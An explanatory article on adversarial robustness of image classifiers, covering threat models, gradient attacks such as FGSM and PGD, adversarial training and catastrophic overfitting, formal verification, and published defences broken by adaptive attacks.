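# Testing adversarially trained neural networks against specifications, and why a simple attack is not enough

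## What a robustness claim says, and how attacks and proofs test it

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep producing correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture as a list of pixel values and return a label. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, shows a photograph of a sloth that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 0.0078, too little for a person to see, makes the classifier label the photograph a race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

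The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right labels for the altered pictures. The attack then mostly fails, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because an attack is a search for alterations that fool the network, and it can miss them. A researcher can search more thoroughly or try to prove that no such alterations exist.

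### The threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed specifically to make a machine learning system produce an erroneous output. The definition needs limits on what an attacker may change, because an attacker who could repaint the whole picture could replace a sloth with a race car, and the classifier would then be right to change its label.

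A threat model sets those limits. It specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. The goal may be to produce any wrong label at all or, for a malware detector, only the label "harmless". Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. An attacker who can also read the network's parameters has "white-box" access and can mount an adaptive attack, which is designed against the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works.

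The permitted changes usually form an ε-ball. Write x for the original input and δ for the change, so that the network receives x + δ. The ball contains every x + δ for which the size of δ is at most ε, and two measures of size are common:

- ℓ∞ norm: the largest single change, max |δᵢ|
- ℓ2 norm: the ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

A robustness figure means little without its norm and radius, because different norms allow very different changes. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change all of them at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps on the brightness scale. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 limits the change to the picture as a whole, so the attacker can change one number by 36 steps or all of them equally by about 0.65 of a step each.

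Real attackers need not stay inside such balls, and Carlini and colleagues call the ℓp threat model (named for the family that includes both norms) "highly limited". They defend it as precise enough to study, and argue that a network that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. However, robustness inside the ball does not imply robustness under those conditions.

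### Robustness as a specification

A specification is a statement of what the network's output must satisfy for every input in a stated set. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as an implication. With f for the network, P for the set of inputs and Q for the set of acceptable outputs:

for every x in P, f(x) lies in Q.

Robustness around one image is a statement of this kind. P is the ε-ball around the image. A classifier gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest, so Q is the set of outputs in which the correct label outscores every other. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The specification requires the margin to be positive everywhere in the ball.

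Requirements that involve no image or label can have the same form. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy example of a drone that must keep its steering angle below 20 whenever an intruder's distance is between 4 and 6 and its angle of approach is between 1 and 5. Here P is the pair of input ranges and Q is the limit on the steering angle. The annual competition for verifiers, programs that try to prove or refute such statements, uses the same format. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem instance as an input condition, an output condition, a network and a time limit. The files describe a violation of the property, which for robustness is an input in the ball for which another class scores highest. The property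 holds if no such input exists.

The words "for every" make specifications hard to test. Even after a million inputs pass, a single counterexample could still refute the statement. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Checking every input is also infeasible, because even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture could take only two values, there would be 2³⁰⁷² pictures to try.

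### Attacks that follow the gradient

Attackers do better than chance because they can compute how to change the input. Training a network requires a loss, a number L(f(x), y) that grows as the network's output for x moves away from the correct label y. The method used to compute how the loss changes with the network's parameters can also compute how it changes with the pixels of x. An attacker can use this gradient with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓL, to determine whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss.

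Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. They treat the loss as if it were a straight-line function of the input, so that a change δ raises it by the sum of δᵢ times the i-th component of the gradient. Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, and the best choice is always the full ε, upwards where the component is positive and downwards where it is negative:

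x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

FGSM takes one gradient computation and one full-sized step. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the result is exact, meaning that no input in the ball has a higher loss. For a deep network it is an approximation, whose accuracy depends on how close to linear the loss is between x and the edge of the ball. FGSM was tested on ordinary networks with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. It gave a shallow classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper "maxout" network one of 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the number of inputs. If a unit has n inputs with weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε can shift the unit's output by εmn, so changes too small to see can add up to a large one.

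Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x + δ), y))).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any δ outside the ball to the nearest permitted point. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this means clipping each component to the range from −ε to ε. The attack increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that the attack typically fooled an undefended classifier of ordinary photographs after three steps. When a network has strong defences, some images take thousands of steps before the network misclassifies them, and the standing recommendation is to run at least 1,000.

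### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Let θ stand for the network's parameters, S for the permitted changes and E for the average over images x with labels y:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change that increases the loss most, while the developer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. Adversarial training alternates between the two problems. It runs an attack on each batch of training images, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats the process with the updated network.

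If the inner maximum in the formula is small for an image, no permitted change fools the network on that image, because the loss is small for all of them. This guarantee does not carry over to training, which uses the loss the attack reached in place of the true maximum. FGSM solves a linear approximation of the inner problem, while PGD searches more thoroughly for a solution to the original.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the balls around sample images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence about attacks of that type, but they acknowledge that isolated points with far higher loss may exist where PGD does not reach. Training can also produce a network whose gradients mislead the attack even though adversarial examples remain,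 a fault called gradient masking. Adversarial training gives no formal guarantee, so researchers judge its results by attacking the trained networks, and stronger attacks provide stronger evidence, according to *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026).

### Adversarial risk and obscurity

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave names to the quantity that matters and the quantity that papers report. In the notation used so far, with ℓ for the loss and N(x) for the permitted neighbourhood of x, the adversarial risk of a network f is

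L(f) = E[ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ].

Nobody can usually compute that maximum, so an evaluator picks an attack a, which takes each image and returns one altered image a(x, y) from the neighbourhood. The result is the surrogate risk:

L̂(f, a) = E[ ℓ(f(a(x, y)), y) ].

The difference is the network's obscurity to that attack:

Obscurity(f, a) = L(f) − L̂(f, a).

Obscurity is never negative. The attack returns one point of N(x), and the loss there cannot exceed the largest loss over N(x). Since this holds for each image, it also holds for the average, so the surrogate can understate the risk but never overstate it. Test error measured on a fresh random sample is roughly as likely to be too high as too low, and more data shrinks this sampling error. More test images don't reduce obscurity, because an attack that misses the worst point near every image will keep missing it near new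 ones.

A low surrogate risk can thus mean either that the network has few adversarial examples or that it has many and the attack cannot find them. Uesato and colleagues call the second case "security via obscurity". Obscurity is as hard to compute as the risk itself, but a second attack can give a lower bound on it. If a new attack b reaches a higher loss than the first attack a, the network's obscurity to a is at least L̂(f, b) − L̂(f, a).

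### Accuracy from above and from below

Papers more often report accuracies than risks. True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly at every point of the ball. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a given attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which the network is correct and a verifier has proved that it stays so throughout the ball. They always stand in the same order:

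certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

An image with a valid proof is robust, and a robust image survives every attack that keeps to the threat model. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the verified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. A better verifier raises the first figure, and a better attack lowers the second.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network. The network is built so that a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Without an attack, the network classifies 81.1% of the test images correctly.

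| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

At the largest radius, more than a fifth of the images have neither a proof nor a known adversarial example. The network may be robust on nearly all of them or on hardly any. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that a verifier with loose bounds undercounts robust images, so a low certified figure can result from the verifier as well as from the network.

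Much confusion comes from treating accuracy under attack as a lower bound on robust accuracy, when it is an upper bound. Goodfellow and Papernot explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that if testing finds n inputs that cause failure, the engineer learns that at least n exist, but security requires knowing that at most n do. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Certified accuracy does give an upper bound on failures, but only for the images in the test set, so it proves nothing about new images.

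### A network with one input

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how an attack can miss and how a proof can stall. Let the input be a single number that the attacker may change by any δ from −1 to 1, so that ε = 1. Let the margin be

g(δ) = 0.5 − 2δ + 4·ReLU(δ − 0.5),

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a standard component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Call this Network A. Network B is the same with 1.2 in place of the constant 0.5. The specification for both is a positive margin for every δ in the range.

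| δ | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of Network A | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Margin of Network B | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Network A violates the specification because its margin is negative for every δ between 0.25 and 0.75. FGSM misses this violation. The margin has a slope of −2 at δ = 0, so the attack increases δ by the full ε, to δ = 1, where the ReLU has brought the margin back to its starting value of 0.5. An evaluator who ran only FGSM would count this input as robust. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the adversarial risk here is 1, the surrogate risk is 0, and the obscurity to FGSM is 1, its maximum.

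PGD with steps of 0.25 moves to δ = 0.25 and then to δ = 0.5, where the margin is −0.5, so the network has failed. Taking more steps would not have found this failure unless the steps were also smaller. With steps of 1, PGD moves from 0 to 1, where the slope is +2, then returns to 0 and alternates between the two points forever. Doldo and colleagues often observed such cycles in real networks, usually on the boundary of the ball. Fixed-step PGD must repeat its path once it revisits a point, so they stop the attack when this happens. This saves a great deal of computation and gives the same result as letting the attack run. That result still doesn't prove robustness, since PGD with steps of 1 cycles on Network A and misses the failure at δ = 0.5.

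On Network B, PGD with steps of 0.25 visits 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, then alternates between the last two (taking the ReLU's slope at its corner as 0, as software usually does). It finds no failure, and none exists, because the true minimum is 0.2. But FGSM also returned "no adversarial example found" for Network A, where it missed a failure, so the evaluator needs a proof to tell the two cases apart.

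The cheapest method of proof is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the calculation by a range. For δ between −1 and 1:

- −2δ lies between −2 and 2.
- δ − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5.
- Four times that ReLU lies between 0 and 2.

Adding the lowest values gives 1.2 − 2 + 0 = −0.8, and adding the highest gives 1.2 + 2 + 2 = 5.2, so the margin must lie between −0.8 and 5.2. That range includes both negative and positive values, so it neither proves nor refutes the specification. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) calls such bounds inconclusive.

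Interval arithmetic gives −0.8 because it treats the two terms as independent, although both contain the same δ. Reaching −0.8 would require δ to be 1 in one term and at most 0.5 in the other. Wang and colleagues give a shorter example. When x is between 0 and 1, so is 2x − x, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 2.

The verifier can fix this by first splitting the range at δ = 0.5, where the ReLU switches on. To the left of that point, the ReLU is 0 and the margin is 1.2 − 2δ, which is never less than 0.2. To the right, plain intervals still give a lower bound of −0.8, so splitting alone does not prove the property. But the ReLU's input cannot be negative there, so the verifier can replace ReLU(δ − 0.5) with δ − 0.5. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) relies on the same substitution, which works because a ReLU is linear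 once the sign of its input is certain. The margin becomes 1.2 − 2δ + 4δ − 2 = 2δ − 0.8, whose minimum over the right-hand piece is 0.2. The margin is therefore positive on both pieces, which proves the property for Network B.

A cruder method also works for the right-hand piece, though it needs more pieces. It keeps plain intervals and halves any whose lower bound is still negative. Three rounds of this produce four intervals, with lower bounds of 0.075, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

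A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Interval arithmetic is sound because the true margin always lies inside the computed range. A verifier is complete if it settles every question correctly given enough time. Interval arithmetic on its own is not complete, since it could not settle the question for Network B. Branch and bound, which combines bounding with splitting, can be both sound and complete. On Network A, the same split gives a minimum of −0.5 at δ = 0.5, and evaluating the network at that point confirms that it is a counterexample. PGD can also find counterexamples, but treating its failure to find one as a proof makes it an unsound verifier.

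A complete verifier may have to check exponentially many cases, because each ReLU whose input might take either sign can double the number, so k of them can produce 2ᵏ. *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes that finding the exact minimum is NP-complete in general, but that any sound lower bound above zero is enough. Most modern verifiers therefore start with bounds that are quick to compute and split into cases only where those bounds are inconclusive, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes. A verifier that runs out of time should answer "unknown". In the scoring that Ladner and colleagues describe, "unknown" earns nothing, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

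### Testing, training and proving

In 2019, Kohli and colleagues at DeepMind organised this material into a research programme. They define a bug as programmers do, as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, and set three tasks: testing efficiently whether a model meets its specifications, training models that do, and formally proving that they do.

They tested agents trained by trial and error as well as image classifiers, searching for situations in which the agents would fail. In minutes, they found failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether. Agents that on average matched human performance at navigating 3D mazes failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones. To prove that a network meets a specification, they treated verification as a search for the largest possible violation and computed a bound on it. They describe the method as "sound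 but incomplete" because a bound that rules out a violation is conclusive, but a true property may go unproved if the bound is too loose.

The limits of testing do the most harm during training. Kohli and colleagues observe that adversarial testing often overestimates how consistent a model is with its specification, because it searches for counterexamples and may miss them. A developer who trains against the same attack relies on that overestimate. Their alternative, certified training, replaces the attack with an interval like the one computed for Network B. It passes this interval through every layer of the network during training and adjusts the parameters to reduce the worst violation the interval allows.

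## Networks trained against a one-step attack

The first networks trained on FGSM examples appeared in the paper that introduced the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on its FGSM version:

½ · L(f(x), y) + ½ · L(f(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)), y).

On MNIST, training on this combined loss cut the maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size added left the error rate at 86% or more, so using the gradient to choose the perturbation mattered.

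In their experiments, FGSM examples computed on a separate, undefended network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples computed on the trained network itself. This looks odd in hindsight, because an attacker who can read a network's parameters should do better than one who can't.

### Label leaking

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) extended the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using Google's Inception v3 image classifier. After FGSM training, the network classified 76.6% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Changing each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255 with FGSM made the photographs easier to classify, raising accuracy to 88.7%.

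Their explanation is that FGSM needs the true label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. Because the attack takes a single full-sized step, the pattern is also simple and predictable. The network can learn to recognise it and infer the label from it, which they call label leaking. The effect vanished when they used an attack with many steps, or a one-step attack that did not use the true label. They therefore advised evaluators to give FGSM the network's own predicted label. Label leaking also occurred with the MNIST network of 2014, but on only 79 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, too few to stand out among its errors.

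*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation. Its experiments produced the same effect without true labels. It treats label leaking as a natural result of one-step training, after which, for small ε, a step along the network's gradient can lower the loss. Under both accounts, the accuracy is high because the attack has become ineffective.

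Preventing the leak did not make the network robust. For their main experiments, Kurakin and colleagues trained on a different one-step attack, which moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. When this attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, accuracy was 73.9% for the trained network and 29.5% for an ordinary one. When the attack took many small steps towards the same class, accuracy fell to 1.5% for the trained network and 0.7% for the ordinary one.

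### How training weakens the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained the gap. One-step training rewards a network for obscurity, in the sense of Uesato and colleagues, as much as for robustness. It can therefore settle on a loss surface where the attack chooses badly, which Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum:

L(f(x_FGSM), y) ≪ max over x′ in the ball of L(f(x′), y).

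Training against a one-step attack unintentionally produces gradient masking. The loss curves so sharply near each image that the gradient there predicts the loss poorly in the rest of the ball.

The researchers examined the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The one-step attack reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the trained network. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so they had not vanished, but they pointed in directions that didn't help the one-step attack.

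Two attacks that take little computation revealed the masked gradient. The first takes a random step of size ε/2, which moves the image out of the sharply curved region, and then a gradient step of size ε/2. The second is a transfer attack, which computes the altered images on a different network and so does not use the masked gradient. The error rates below are for 10,000 test images with ε = 16/256.

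| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

On its own, the one-step attack raised the error rate by less than five points. Adding a random step, which required no extra gradient computation, raised it to almost 65%. Two gradient steps raised it less, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. The transfer attack was also stronger than the direct attack on the adversarially trained network, but much weaker on the ordinary network.

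Training on the stronger one-step attack still left networks vulnerable to attacks with more steps. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained a network that had over 90% accuracy against the random-step attack but 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

A network's parameters shape the adversarial examples it trains on. Ensemble adversarial training addresses this by taking some of the examples from other networks, trained beforehand and then frozen, whose gradients the new network cannot distort. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, this reduced the worst error rate under transfer attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%; the error rate with no attack was 20.2%. The network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not inspect the defences. Ensemble training brought no real improvement against attackers who could read the parameters and used a random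 step or many steps, so it defends under a narrower threat model than most robustness figures assume.

### Catastrophic overfitting

By 2018 most researchers had switched from FGSM training to PGD training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived FGSM training by starting each step from a random point in the ball. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, and tested it with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starts.

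| Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

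The zeros are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes moderately robust early in training and then suddenly loses all its robustness. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) followed one such run with the same architecture and ε. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, which is about what these networks score with no attack.

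Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training on a similar network and saved a copy every 25 batches. The collapse took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Accuracy on unaltered images rose during the collapse, so a developer watching the usual training statistics would have seen nothing wrong. A weak form of PGD also failed to detect it. Accuracy was 86% against PGD with three steps of 2/255, but PGD with ten steps broke the network.

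### How far the remedies work

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy against it dropped suddenly. This keeps whatever robustness the network had by then, but the table shows a loss of about 14 points of accuracy on unaltered images.

The random start works better, though apparently not for the reason its inventors gave. FGSM from the original image changes pixel values by the full ε or not at all, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Wong and colleagues suggested that the network becomes robust only at those extremes, and they found that successful attacks on collapsed networks tended to lie in between, as the failure of Network A did. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples forced to the corners of the ball, where every change is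 exactly +ε or −ε. Accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training on smaller changes was evidently unnecessary.

They argue instead that the random start helps by making the change to the input smaller. Some of the gradient step cancels the random one, and clipping removes more. With a step of 10/255, the average change is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255, and the error in FGSM's linear approximation grows roughly with the square of that length. So they tried plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. With early stopping, it reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start, while the full step of 8/255 reached 36.4%.

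If so, a random start should only move the collapse to larger ε, and this happened on CIFAR-10. Plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255. With a random start it worked up to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero again. Two-step PGD training also collapsed, at even larger ε.

Their remedy, GradAlign, targets the curvature directly. Since FGSM is exact when the gradient is constant, they measured how constant it is by comparing the gradient at x with the gradient at a random nearby point x + η:

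alignment = E[ cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)) ].

An alignment of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In the run that collapsed at epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. GradAlign adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to 1 − alignment. With this penalty, FGSM training did not collapse even at ε = 32/255, or over 200 epochs at a smaller radius. Training took about three times as long, because the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient.

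The ImageNet results are less consistent with this pattern. At ε = 6/255, FGSM training from a random start collapsed after three epochs, but plain FGSM training did not. The experiment took too much compute to repeat with other random seeds, so the difference may be due to chance.

### The disputed cause

Researchers broadly agree on the symptoms: accuracy under PGD collapses, accuracy under FGSM rises, and the one-step direction no longer matches the direction PGD finds. GradAlign is good evidence that the loss of alignment is part of the mechanism, because preventing that loss prevents the collapse. Researchers have not settled why alignment breaks down so abruptly, and papers from 2025 and 2026 give quite different answers.

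*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift* attributes the collapse to drift in the network's parameters. Pan kept a running average of the parameters, which stayed robust while the current parameters collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed parameters changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69–77% of the accuracy under PGD, so minimizing the loss does almost nothing to move the parameters back. Pan's remedy resets the parameters to their average when accuracy under PGD drops. It prevented collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs of a more elaborate one-step method, two of which had collapsed without it. It could not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where Pan had measured the drift, because the average eventually drifts there too.

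*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the collapse to the network forgetting features shared by several classes. Its measure of the network's reliance on these features fell sharply after the collapse. But comparing the network at different stages of training cannot show whether the forgetting causes the collapse or accompanies it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM pattern to a backdoor trigger, a planted signal that switches a network's output. This resembles the 2016 account of label leaking. These explanations could all be true at once, since they describe the parameters, the features and the input respectively, but nobody has yet shown how they connect.

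### The case for one-step training

Training against a one-step attack is attractive because it is fast. Wong and colleagues reached 45% accuracy under PGD after 6 minutes of training. PGD training took 17 minutes with the same speed-ups and over 80 hours with the original PGD code. They also had some proof that the robustness was real. On small MNIST networks, an exact verifier certified 96.8% of test images at ε = 0.1 after FGSM training from a random start, and 96.7% after PGD training. At ε = 0.3, the radius used in training, verification was too slow to finish.

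*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared about twenty fast methods using one architecture and one training schedule per dataset. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, PGD training with averaged parameters scored 50.5% under AutoAttack and took 7,027 seconds. LIET, a one-step method that Pan and Yao helped invent, removes label information during training. It scored 50.0% and took 2,605 seconds. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, LIET matched PGD in less than half the time. GradAlign scored 48.0% on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet it took longer than PGD training. A newer variant of FGSM, from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), needs only 2% more compute than plain FGSM training and reaches 49.6% on CIFAR-10 when combined with a noisy start and a consistency term.

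A well-chosen one-step method can come within one percentage point of PGD training, but success on one dataset does not reliably predict success on another. NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images, scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training scored 26.9%.

The safeguards also depend on the attack used for monitoring. Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against ten-step PGD. This is why even plain FGSM training scored 37.3% in their benchmark instead of zero. But one of Pan's later runs collapsed while its score against ten-step PGD stayed high. In the benchmark, a one-step training method called SSAT kept 51.5% accuracy against 50-step PGD but 38.3% against AutoAttack.

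## Published defences that failed against attacks designed for them

In one-step training, the network learns to mask its gradients without being designed to. Many other defences add a component to the classifier, such as a filter that cleans each image or a step that randomly resizes it. These components can also disrupt the gradient, and PGD then fails for reasons unrelated to robustness.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers had argued for robustness against white-box attackers without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, under the threat model that each original paper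 had set.

### Shattered gradients

Athalye and colleagues call a gradient shattered when some step in the defence has no derivative, or a useless one. For example, suppose a defence rounds a pixel value to the nearest tenth, and the network's margin is 0.55 minus the rounded value. A pixel at 0.5 gives a margin of 0.05. An attacker who may change the pixel by up to 0.06 can raise it to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and brings the margin down to −0.05. But rounding removes the effect of a tiny change to the pixel, so the gradient at 0.5 is 0 and PGD never moves from there.

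Their remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the network's output, and a backward pass, which works out how much each earlier step contributed to it. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. If the defence applies a transformation t that returns nearly the same picture it received, the stand-in can be the identity function, whose slope is 1:

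∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = t(x).

In the rounding example this gives the margin a slope of −1 instead of 0, so the attack raises the pixel and finds the failure. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps.

One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten thresholds, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wrote a special version of PGD for these codes and reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%, or 1% at half that radius. Using such an approximation on both passes made the attack many times weaker, because the attacker was then optimising against a different network.

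BPDA also worked against JPEG compression, one of five image transformations tested in another of the papers. The strongest of the five had kept more than 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly classified, but that figure fell to 0%.

### Random gradients

Some defences make a random choice each time they classify a picture. The gradient then depends on the draw, and a change that fools the network on one draw may not fool it on the next. An attacker can deal with this by attacking the average, a technique called expectation over transformation, or EOT. If r stands for the random choice, then

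∇ₓE[L(f_r(x), y)] = E[∇ₓL(f_r(x), y)],

because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The attacker runs the same picture through the defence several times, averages the gradients and takes one step.

Stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off randomly chosen units in each layer, took little work to break. The original tests used only a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each one, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

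Another defence resizes each photograph to a random size and pads it with zeros at random. Its inventors attacked it using a set of resizing patterns fixed in advance, but the attack overfitted to those patterns, and the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the photographs that it normally got right. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) avoids having to list every pattern by drawing new ones at each step. It reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the photograph in all ten trials.

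### Vanishing and exploding gradients

PixelDefend cleans each picture before classification by adjusting its pixels to make it more probable according to a generative model, a network that estimates how probable a picture is. This requires a long chain of computations, and gradients passed back through it tend to shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The PixelDefend paper therefore described an attack on the whole system as impractical. BPDA bypasses the chain on the backward pass, and it cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 9%.

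A change of variables is another way round a long chain. Athalye and colleagues developed it for Defense-GAN, which uses a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a handwritten digit. To classify a picture x, Defense-GAN searches for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) in place of x. Differentiating through that search breaks the gradient. The attacker can search over z instead of over pixels, by minimizing

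‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong and c sets the balance between a small change and a wrong label. Every picture this produces is one the generator can already make, so a perfect search would return it unchanged, and the gradient has to pass through G only once. The attack always succeeded against an idealised Defense-GAN with a perfect search, using changes about one and a half times as large as an undefended classifier requires.

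This attack failed against the real Defense-GAN, whose search is imperfect and shifts the attacker's picture to a slightly different one. BPDA succeeded on 45% of the pictures, leaving an accuracy of 55%. Athalye and colleagues therefore count the defence as only partly broken, although they regard the idea behind it as refuted. A better attack might lower the accuracy further.

| Defence | Data | Original evaluation | After the new attack |
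|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
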